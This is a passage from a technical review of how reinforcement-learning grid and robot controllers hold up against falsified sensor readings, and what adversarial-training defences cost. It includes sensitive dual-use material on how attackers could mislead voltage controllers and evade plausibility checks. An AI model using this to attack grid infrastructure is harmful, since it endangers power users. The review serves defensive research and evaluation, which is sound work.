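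That reply would be sound if the slope were constant across the permitted range, and Qu and colleagues' derivation omits the terms that describe how it changes. The controller in the example has a gap of almost exactly 1 and a Jacobian of zero at the true reading, so it satisfies both parts of the loss, yet a 0.02 p.u. error defeats it. Training on many nearby states might prevent such a sharp change, but the loss itself doesn't rule it out. Measuring the gap in raw scores instead of probabilities would fix this particular problem.

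The Atari tests don't settle the question of masking either. Qu and colleagues' version of PGD follows the gradient of the cross-entropy, a function of the probabilities, so it would find nothing in the example above. Each of its $K$ steps covers only $1/K$ of the permitted distance, so the attack reaches the edge of the range only if every step goes the same way. Chung and Zhang's longer steps avoid this limitation. An attack on the raw scores, or one that needs no gradients, would check for masking more directly.

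Wu and colleagues include distillation among the main families of defences for reinforcement learning, but there appears to be no published test of robust distillation on a grid controller, so its effect on voltage violations, overloads or blackouts is unknown. The method would appeal to utilities because they could protect an existing controller without building an attack simulator. The 100,000 recorded decisions would still have to come from simulation, because a controller that acts once an hour would take more than 11 years to produce them.

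The loss would also need changes for some grid equipment. A capacitor that is either on or off has only one action besides the teacher's choice, so the entropy $H$ is always zero and the student learns nothing. For a regulator with 33 tap positions, the loss encourages the student to treat all 32 alternatives as equally likely. A neighbouring position would do little harm, but if an attack overturns the teacher's choice, the student may be no more likely to pick one than a position at the far end of the range. Giving more weight to neighbouring positions would avoid this but would also narrow the gap that protects the original choice.

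## What the defences cost in normal operation

In the main studies of line outages and of PGD attacks on voltage readings, the defended controller did better than the undefended one even without an attack. Some other grid studies found that it did somewhat worse. One would expect this, since every defence described so far changes how a controller responds to its readings, which are correct in normal operation.

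### Why protection should cost something

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off with two bridges over a valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. A traveller with a clear view takes the short bridge, but in heavy fog the wide one is safer. A controller that can't tell whether its readings are false has to allow for the possibility that they are, so it takes the wide bridge even when they are accurate.

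A controller that trusts its readings can hold a feeder's voltage at 1.04 p.u., while one that allows for false readings might hold it at 1.00, near the middle of the permitted band. If the loads draw a fixed amount of power, the lower voltage raises the current by 4%. Losses in the wires grow with the square of the current, so they are about 8% higher, with or without an attack.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule for how much of this cost a controller should accept. They weaken the attacker during training so that a well-adapted policy could still recover a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case reward and the unattacked reward. The best policy then prefers a safer action to a riskier one roughly when

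$$G>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,L$$

where $L$ is the reward the safer action gives up without an attack and $G$ is what it gains under the worst attack. At $\alpha=0.6$, the controller would move from 1.04 to 1.00 p.u. only if each dollar of extra losses bought more than $1.50 of protection. At $\alpha=0.2$, 25 cents of protection would be enough.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) concludes that protection need not reduce unattacked performance. As noted earlier, however, its argument looks doubtful for voltages that may be off by 0.1 p.u.

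### How a defended controller can do better

The bridge argument is about the best possible policies, and real training rarely finds them. Let $V^*$ be the highest reward any policy could earn without an attack, and let $h$ be the part of it that even a perfectly trained robust policy gives up. If imperfect training costs the undefended agent a further $g_u$ and the defended one $g_d$, their unattacked rewards are

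$$V_u=V^*-g_u,\qquad V_d=V^*-h-g_d$$

and the difference that a study measures is

$$V_d-V_u=g_u-g_d-h$$

Suppose the best possible return in normal operation is $V^*=100$. The defence itself lowers the return by $h=5$, and imperfect training lowers it by $g_u=20$ for the undefended agent and $g_d=8$ for the defended one. The defended agent then earns 87 and the undefended one 80, so the defence appears to improve normal operation by 7. If better training cut $g_u$ to 2, the undefended agent would earn 98, and the same defence would reduce the return by 11.

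A gain in normal operation is therefore consistent with the trade-off. It shows that the undefended agent could still have improved, and that the defended agent gained more from its harder training than it lost by hedging. A utility whose only alternative is that undefended agent still benefits, but the gain could disappear if someone trained the undefended agent better.

### Relative changes without an attack

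The table compares defended controllers with undefended ones. Competition scores can be negative, so their changes are in points.

| Study | Measure | Change with the defence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, learned adversary | Steps survived; score | +17%; +15.1 points | Better |
| Omnes and colleagues | Score | +5.8 to +15.5 points | Better, but the agents came from different teams |
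| Chung and Zhang, PGD | Daily penalty (the reward with its sign reversed) | −5.3% | Better |
| Wan and colleagues | Reward | About 5% lower | Worse |
| Liu and Wu | Power loss | −14% on 33 buses, +8% on 69 | Mixed |
| Chen and colleagues | Power loss | +8.2% on 13 buses, +3.9% on 123, +12% on 8,500 nodes | Worse |

Broda-Milian and colleagues' defended battery controller also did worse than the undefended one when there was no attack. The rows use different measures, so averaging them would mean little. Two studies trained the same agent with and without attacks and found a clear gain, which both measured in reward or survival. In both, the undefended agent had obvious room for improvement.

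### Equal training

Pan and colleagues trained their defended agent for 200 epochs but don't say whether the undefended agent had as many. If it had only the first 100, the shorter training could explain some of its 15.1-point deficit.

The agents trained against random outages also had 200 epochs, so they provide a partial check on whether longer training alone raises the score. Without attacks, they scored 42.2 and 44.9, compared with 41.2 for the undefended agent. These differences are small relative to the standard errors, so the extra 100 epochs seem to have made little difference. The agent trained against the learned adversary scored 11 to 14 points more than they did after the same number of epochs. However, random outages may have lowered the unattacked score by about as much as the extra training raised it. Training for another 100 epochs without any adversary would settle the question.

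Chung and Zhang gave all three voltage controllers the same amount of training, but the undefended one learned most slowly and may have needed more. Without attacks, its reward was only 0.38 a day lower than the PGD-trained agent's. Its roughly 13 voltage violations a day would account for the whole difference if they averaged 0.03 p.u. outside the band. A better-trained undefended agent that avoided these violations might match or beat the PGD-trained one.

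The forecast-error study has the most even comparison, at least nominally. Chen and colleagues gave ordinary and robust DDPG the same network sizes, learning rates and memory, and the robust version had higher losses on all three feeders.

### Stronger undefended controllers

Experiments on simulated robots show that the measured loss from a defence can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Nakanishi and colleagues added Zhang and colleagues' policy regulariser to two learning algorithms and tested both on HalfCheetah, a running robot. Without attacks, the regulariser reduced the reward from 10,985 to 6,350 (42%) with soft actor-critic (SAC) and from 5,917 to 5,613 (5%) with PPO. The two defended controllers earned fairly similar rewards, so the losses differ mainly because undefended SAC scored much higher than undefended PPO. Comparing the defended SAC controller with the undefended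 PPO one would have shown a 7% gain.

The regulariser that caused the 42% loss did protect SAC against attacks. Under the most harmful of them, SAC earned a reward of about zero without the regulariser and 2,026 with it. Nakanishi and colleagues' own method raised this to 4,647, and earned 6,027 when not attacked.

The cost also depends on the task. On the other three robots, the regulariser changed SAC's unattacked reward by about 3% or less. It raised PPO's by 20% on Hopper and 11% on Walker2d, two tasks on which undefended PPO was erratic. Its reward there had a standard deviation of more than 800 from episode to episode, compared with 71 and 6 for the defended versions. This fits the idea that a defence improves normal operation mainly when ordinary training has gone badly. (The figures come from the middle-ranked training run of each kind, over 20 episodes.)

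Pan and colleagues also report a stronger undefended baseline. When they tested whether an adversary trained on one agent also works on others, the undefended KAIST agent scored 47.9 and survived 790 steps without attacks. This agent appears to be the released competition winner, whereas the 41.2 baseline is an average over three models. Measured against 47.9, the gain from adversarial training shrinks from 15.1 points to 8.4, and it might disappear against an even stronger agent. The PARL agent already survived all 864 steps without attacks, so a defence could not have increased its survival time.

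The same test offers some indirect evidence of a trade-off. The NANYANG agent scored 2.7 without attacks, far below the KAIST agent, but outscored it against two of the three adversaries. Pan and colleagues suggest that this may be because NANYANG combines two agents and chooses between their actions. If so, the result is evidence for the value of ensembles as much as for a trade-off between robustness and nominal performance.

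### What the extra power loss buys

The increases in power loss over ordinary DDPG probably overstate the drawback of robust DDPG, because ordinary DDPG violated the voltage limits at rates of 2.3%, 7.6% and 6.3% on the three feeders, while the robust version had no violations. A controller that ignores the limits can use more settings, including some with lower losses.

The conventional optimiser is a fairer baseline because it also had no violations. Robust DDPG lost 14% more power than the optimiser on the 13-bus feeder, but 9% less on the 123-bus feeder and 13% less on the 8,500-node feeder. Chen and colleagues suggest that inaccuracies in the optimiser's network model hurt its performance on large feeders. The optimiser would also be impractical on the largest feeder, because it took more than half an hour per decision and the data come at half-hour intervals.

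All the controllers received forecasts with ordinary errors, so none of these results quite measures nominal performance. But when the four learned controllers were trained on the 13-bus feeder using the true values, robust DDPG also earned the lowest reward. Some of the performance loss therefore probably remains when the forecasts are right.

The financial cost looks small. At the $20 per megawatt-hour that Chen and colleagues use, the additional losses relative to ordinary DDPG cost about $540 a year on the 13-bus feeder, $880 on the 123-bus feeder and $7,400 on the largest. Most utilities would pay that to eliminate violation rates of several percent. Whether they would pay it to protect against rare attacks is less clear and depends on how much damage an attack would do.

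### Switching and wear

A controller can wear out regulators and capacitor banks even when power losses and rewards look acceptable. Chung and Zhang's PGD-trained agent made about 150 switchings a day under attack, and that was the lower of its two rates. If ten devices shared them equally, each would switch 15 times a day, but one regulator could have made most of them. The count also doesn't separate tap changes from adjustments to inverters and batteries, which don't cause this kind of wear.

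Wear depends much more on the switching rate without an attack than on the rate during one, since attacks are rare, but Chung and Zhang don't report the rate without an attack for any agent. The reward gives only a loose upper limit. Each tap step or capacitor switching adds 1/33 to the penalty, so the PGD-trained agent's daily penalty of 6.73 could include at most 222 of them, or about nine an hour. The limit for the undefended agent is about ten an hour. Either agent could have switched far more often than the other within these limits.

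Chen and colleagues charge $0.10 per switching in their reward. On the 13-bus feeder, the robust controller's extra losses cost about $1.50 a day, the same as 15 switchings, so a modest change in switching could double the cost of the defence or cancel it. They show the robust controller's device settings for only one day and give no switching totals, so it is unclear which happened. If a tap change costs $1 in wear, a controller trained with a price of $0.10 will also switch too much and still earn a good reward.

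### Training time and attack strength

Adversarial training also takes more computation. Each update of an ordinary deep Q-network takes roughly one forward and backward pass through the network, and 20 steps of PGD add about 20 more. On Chung and Zhang's schedule of attacks, PGD training needed about ten times as many passes as ordinary training, and FGSM training about 1.4 times as many. Total training time would have grown by a smaller factor, because the simulator also has to solve the power flow at every step.

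Training a separate adversary also requires more simulation. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, PPO needed 5 million steps on most tasks and 10 million when it trained in alternation with an adversary. For SAC on HalfCheetah, adding a PPO adversary raised the number of steps from 1 million to 6 million. At one step an hour, 5 million more steps would be about 570 years of simulated feeder operation. Nakanishi and colleagues' method avoids these extra steps by computing the adversary from the controller's existing value estimates.

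The extra work falls in development and need not slow the finished controller. Ordinary and robust DDPG took almost the same time per decision, differing by less than a millisecond on every feeder. But a utility would have to repeat the extra work whenever it retrained the controller after a change to the network.

Training can also fail if the attacks are too strong or start too early. If an attack ruins the outcome whatever the agent does, all its actions earn about the same reward, so it can't learn which are better. This may be why Chung and Zhang, like Pan and colleagues, found they had to begin with ordinary training. Nakanishi and colleagues had similar trouble with a four-legged robot. One version of their method became too pessimistic when every observation in training was false, but an even mix of true and false observations generally worked well.

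The strength of the attacks used in training also affects nominal performance. On HalfCheetah, Schott and colleagues found that agents trained with a single perturbation size were robust mainly to that size. Drawing the size at random gave broader protection. Adapting it to each state, with $\alpha=0.6$, gave higher rewards than random sizes, both without attacks and at every attack level tested. On a feeder, this would mean using small falsifications on a heavily loaded evening, when the controller has little room for error, and larger ones overnight. The evidence so far comes from one robot and three training runs per setting, all starting from an agent that already performed well without attacks.

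## Whether the defences survive stronger attacks

Chung and Zhang's PGD-trained controller had no voltage violations on 50 days of PGD attacks. PGD may have missed more harmful false readings within the same bound, so this result doesn't establish that the controller is robust. Their FGSM-trained controller had no violations under FGSM but had some under PGD.

### Attacks that plan over a whole day

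PGD searches for the false reading that leads the controller to the worst next action, judged by the controller's Q-values. Repeating this at every step may not do the most harm over the day. In the earlier example of a battery emptied at noon, suppose the attacker could instead mislead the controller into moving a regulator by one tap. According to the Q-values, the tap change would lower the total reward by 0.03, while emptying the battery would lower it by only 0.02 because the controller would normally recharge it before the evening. PGD therefore chooses the tap change. An attacker who plans ahead would empty the battery and then keep the controller from recharging it, and the low voltages that evening might lower the reward by 0.20.

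In Chung and Zhang's results for the undefended controller, PGD lowered the estimated value of the chosen action by 1.88 per attacked step, compared with 0.93 for FGSM, but FGSM lowered the daily reward more. An attacker trained to reduce the daily reward might therefore do more harm than either.

Tjhay and colleagues' topology controller lost far more reward under a learned adversary than under a gradient attack, although the learned adversary also had more freedom.

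### The learned optimal adversary

Zhang and colleagues followed their SA-MDP paper with *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which trains an attacker of this kind against a fixed controller:

1. The adversary's network receives the true state $s$ and outputs a change for each reading.
2. The program clips each change to the bound $\delta$ and passes the resulting false state $\hat s$ to the controller.
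3. The controller acts on $\hat s$. The simulator moves on from the true state $s$ and computes the reward $r$.
4. The adversary receives $-r$. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts its parameters to increase its total reward over the episode.

The adversary needs access to the true state but not to the controller's parameters or gradients. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because a neural network only approximates the best attacker.

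The tests used four simulated robots. Without an attack, the undefended Ant controller earned a reward of 5,687. The strongest earlier attack brought the robot to a halt and cut the reward to 268. The learned adversary made it walk in the wrong direction, which reduced the reward to −872.

Controllers trained with the policy regulariser did much better, but earlier tests had overstated how robust they were. On Ant, the regularised controller lost 21% of its reward under the strongest earlier attack and 41% under the learned adversary. On Walker2d, the losses were 18% and 35%.

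Smoothing a neural network isn't always enough, as a small maze experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. They computed the best route exactly, without a neural network, and let an adversary shift the agent's reported position by one cell. The agent repeatedly walked into traps because it chose the correct move for the reported cell, while the neighbouring cell it actually occupied required a different one. A policy with memory, designed for this adversary, almost eliminated the problem.

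### Alternating training

Zhang and colleagues' defence, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), alternates between updating the controller against a fixed adversary and updating the adversary against a fixed controller. The adversary therefore adapts to each new version of the controller, unlike the frozen adversary that Pan and colleagues used for line outages. Zhang and colleagues also gave some controllers a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from earlier readings.

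The table gives the lowest average reward under six types of attack, including the learned adversary.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Gradient-based adversarial training | 291 | 733 | −672 | 447 |
| Policy regulariser | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
| Alternating | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| Alternating, with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
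| Alternating, with memory and regulariser | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

The combination in the last row was the most robust on every robot, and it reduced the reward earned without attacks by at most 14%. Alternating training alone did worse than the regulariser on all four robots. The paper's text says that it did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but the published figures show the opposite. Memory without adversarial training gave little protection.

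The second row matters most for voltage control, because that method, like Chung and Zhang's, attacks the controller during training by following gradients of its value estimates. On Hopper and Walker2d, the method left the controller less robust than training without a defence. Chung and Zhang's controller may not share this weakness, because it uses a different learning algorithm and chooses from fixed settings. However, nobody has tested it against a learned adversary.

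Zhang and colleagues also found that training worked less well when the controller learned from the true states instead of the false ones. Dini and colleagues update their frequency controllers' actors on true observations, so their method may have the same disadvantage.

The ATLA results also weaken the case for freezing the adversary. Pan and colleagues froze theirs partly because of earlier evidence that alternating training adds no robustness, but that evidence came from adversaries that act in the environment rather than falsify observations. Broda-Milian and colleagues used alternating training against false readings, with the mixed results described earlier.

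### Attacks and defences since 2025

Newer results show that testing against one learned adversary isn't enough. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used both Zhang and colleagues' adversary and a later one called PA-AD, which learns which way to push the controller's decision, then computes a false reading that pushes it that way. PA-AD reduced an undefended Ant controller's reward to −3,107, compared with −1,398 for the older adversary. On Hopper, the older adversary was stronger, reducing the reward to 79, compared with 823 for PA-AD. For the defended Hopper controller, an attack from 2020 did slightly more harm than either.

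Li, Lv and colleagues also tested controllers trained only against the strongest adversary they could compute. On Ant, such a controller earned a reward of 1,709 without an attack and 1,648 under the worst of the six attacks, a loss of less than 4%, but the ordinary controller earned 5,381 without an attack. The researchers argue that a very strong adversary makes training get stuck at policies that are robust but perform poorly. Their method, BARPO, adjusts the adversary's strength to avoid this. In their tests, it consistently did better than training against the strongest adversary.

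Duan, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks In Reinforcement Learning From Policy Distribution Perspective*, point out that attacks aimed at one sampled action may hardly affect the rest of a controller's action probabilities. Their version of PGD tries to change the whole distribution, and on three robot navigation tasks it was more effective than the attacks they compared it with. It would be a useful test for inverters, whose settings are continuous. For falsified commands, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a controller to expect an adversary that alters its actions, and reports better robustness on several continuous control tasks. None of these experiments used a power grid.

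### A checklist for the grid studies

These results suggest six questions to ask about a defended grid controller:

- Did the testers compute the attack on the defended controller itself? Such an adaptive attack can find weaknesses that the defence introduced.
- Did they try an attack with a different objective from the one in training?
- Did they go beyond the bound used in training?
- Did they train an adversary to plan over the whole episode?
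- Did they repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices?
- Did they report violations, overloads or blackouts as well as reward?

| | Chung and Zhang | Pan and colleagues | Omnes and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the tests | False voltages | Line outages | Line outages | None, only forecast errors |
| Computed on the defended controller | Implied, not stated | Not reported | No, same rule for all agents | No attack |
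| Different objective | No | Random outages | Separate N-1 test | No attack |
| Larger bound | No | No | Not reported | No attack |
| Learned adversary | No | Yes | No | No |
| Several seeds | Not reported | Three trained models | Not reported | Not reported for the tests |
| Physical harm | Voltage violations | Steps survived | Overloads after simulated outages | Voltage violations |

No study meets all six conditions. Pan and colleagues come closest. Their learned adversary exposed the weakness of the agents trained on random outages, but they don't report training a new adversary against the defended agent. Omnes and colleagues write that an agent robust to the optimal adversary is robust to all adversaries, which holds only if the adversary is optimal against that particular agent. Every defended agent therefore needs a newly trained adversary.

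The missing test would be fairly simple. Researchers would freeze the defended controller, train several adversaries against it from different starting points, and report the most harmful one. They should also test attackers trained on other controllers, as Shereen and colleagues' microgrid results showed.

Robustness can vary between training runs that use different random seeds. If 30% of runs produced a fragile controller, a study with one run would have a 70% chance of finding none, and a study with three runs would have a 34% chance. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 controllers of each kind, attacked them all and reported results for the one with median robustness.

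A violation count is also more informative when reported with the remaining margin. Chen and colleagues' robust controller had no violations on the 13-bus feeder, but its highest voltage was 1.0484 p.u. One mistaken upward tap step at that point would have raised the voltage to about 1.055 p.u., exceeding the limit. Their tests didn't include an attacker who could cause such a mistake.

### Whether a 0.1 p.u. falsification is realistic

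Chung and Zhang say they chose a bound of 0.1 p.u. to challenge the controller without creating unrealistic states. This bound is twice the permitted voltage deviation. On a 240-volt supply, where the permitted range is 228 to 252 volts, a true reading of 240 could appear as anything from 216 to 264.

As a stress test, this has some merit. An intruder who controls a communication link can send any number, and a feeder with few meters offers little to compare it with. A controller that could withstand every falsification of up to 0.1 p.u. would also withstand every smaller one. For a normal voltage, 0.1 p.u. also matches the 10% limit that Tjhay and colleagues used for changes likely to escape a utility's data checks. (Their case was a transmission grid, so the limit may not carry over to a feeder.)

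The argument on the other side is that simple plausibility checks would catch many of these readings. The voltage drop between two neighbouring buses is roughly

$$\Delta V\approx RP+XQ$$

where $R$ and $X$ are the line's resistance and reactance, and $P$ and $Q$ are the active and reactive power it carries. With $R=0.01$, $X=0.02$, $P=0.5$ and $Q=0.2$, all in per unit, the drop is 0.009 p.u. If an attacker raised one reading by 0.1 and lowered the other by 0.1, the reported difference would be about 0.2 p.u., more than twenty times what the power flow can explain. Chung and Zhang themselves cite a detector that checks whether voltages are consistent across the network and over time, but they tested their controller without one.

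A check of this kind limits the pattern of the false readings more than their size. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents a library and benchmark for adversarial reinforcement learning, notes that attacks are harder to detect when they stay consistent from step to step. A better test would therefore limit how much the error $\eta$ may differ between neighbouring buses $i$ and $j$, and how fast it may change:

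$$|\eta_{i,t}|\le\delta,\qquad |\eta_{i,t}-\eta_{j,t}|\le\kappa,\qquad |\eta_{i,t}-\eta_{i,t-1}|\le\rho$$

The utility's own checks would determine $\kappa$ and $\rho$. The last condition makes the attacker's options depend on its previous falsification, so the SA-MDP's state would have to include that falsification.

Testing only at 0.1 p.u. is risky even if that is the right bound on attacks. The worst attack within 0.1 p.u. is at least as harmful as the worst within 0.02 p.u., but PGD may find a harmful reading in the smaller range and miss it in the larger one. In Schott and colleagues' study, a running robot was robust mainly to the perturbation size it had trained on. A controller trained at 0.1 p.u. therefore also needs tests at smaller sizes, such as 0.005, 0.02 and 0.05 p.u.

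The size of the bound also makes Chung and Zhang's result of zero violations harder to interpret. If the test days had required opposite actions at the two voltage limits, and the other inputs had not shown which limit was near, the situation would have matched the earlier two-state example. The worst attack would then have caused at least one violation whatever the controller. So either PGD did not find the worst attack, or the feeder could stay within its limits without accurate voltage readings. Training a controller that receives no voltages would help to tell which. If it also had no violations, the test days would be too easy to show much about resistance to false readings.

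### What a formal guarantee would add

A proof covers all of the permitted false readings, while an attack tests only some of them. Smoothing and convex relaxation can certify single decisions. Neural network verifiers can get tighter bounds than a single relaxation by splitting the problem into cases.

Suppose an inverter's response to a voltage deviation $x$ between −0.02 and 0.02 is $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, and this response must stay below 0.03. Each term is at most 0.02, so bounding them separately and adding the results gives 0.04, which is too loose to prove that the response meets the requirement. But the two terms are never both positive, so treating positive and negative $x$ as separate cases gives a bound of 0.02, which is tight enough.

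The verifier α,β-CROWN combines tighter bounds with this kind of case splitting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using it for control systems. Chung and Zhang's network has 2,048 hidden units that can each be on or off. When the readings can vary only slightly, most of these units stay in one state, so few cases need splitting. When the readings can vary by 0.1 p.u., many more units could switch, and each one can double the number of cases.

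Proving that a neural network's generator settings stay within limits doesn't prove that the grid's voltages do, because the voltages also depend on the power-flow equations. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) compares two designs for networks that set a grid's generators. One predicts the generator settings and leaves a separate solver to calculate the voltages. The other predicts the real and imaginary parts of every bus voltage, so a verifier can check the voltage limits algebraically without the solver. However, the second design doesn't guarantee that supply and demand balance, whereas the first does whenever the solver finds a solution. Both networks choose settings from the electrical demand and are not reinforcement learning controllers.

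For a controller with fixed settings, one could use a verifier to find every action it might take under any permitted false reading, then run an ordinary power flow for each. If five regulators could each end up in any of four positions, and four capacitors could be on or off, one true state would require $4^5\times2^4=16{,}384$ power flows. This is practical for a few critical states but not for every state that might occur in a day.

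A safety shield is a simpler alternative that intercepts a dangerous action before it reaches the equipment and substitutes a safe one. Schott and colleagues consider shields suitable for well-controlled environments with uncertainties that are easy to measure. If a shield uses the same falsified voltages as the controller, it may let the wrong action through.

There appears to be no published proof that a learned grid controller keeps voltages or line loadings within limits for every falsification of its readings within a stated bound. Work on frequency control concentrates on stability. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026), for example, trains a neural controller under a stability constraint. A stable controller brings the frequency to a steady value after a disturbance, but false readings can make that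 value wrong, just as a constant false reading can shift the voltage under a conventional controller.

Some checks called verification also rely on sampling. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains networks to judge whether a power system is stable, then searches random operating conditions that the networks classify as stable for counterexamples. It adds any counterexamples and similar conditions to the training data and repeats the process, finishing with a much larger set of samples. The paper calls a criterion that passes this check "almost certainly valid". Rare exceptions may remain for an attacker to exploit, as with a test that finds zero violations.
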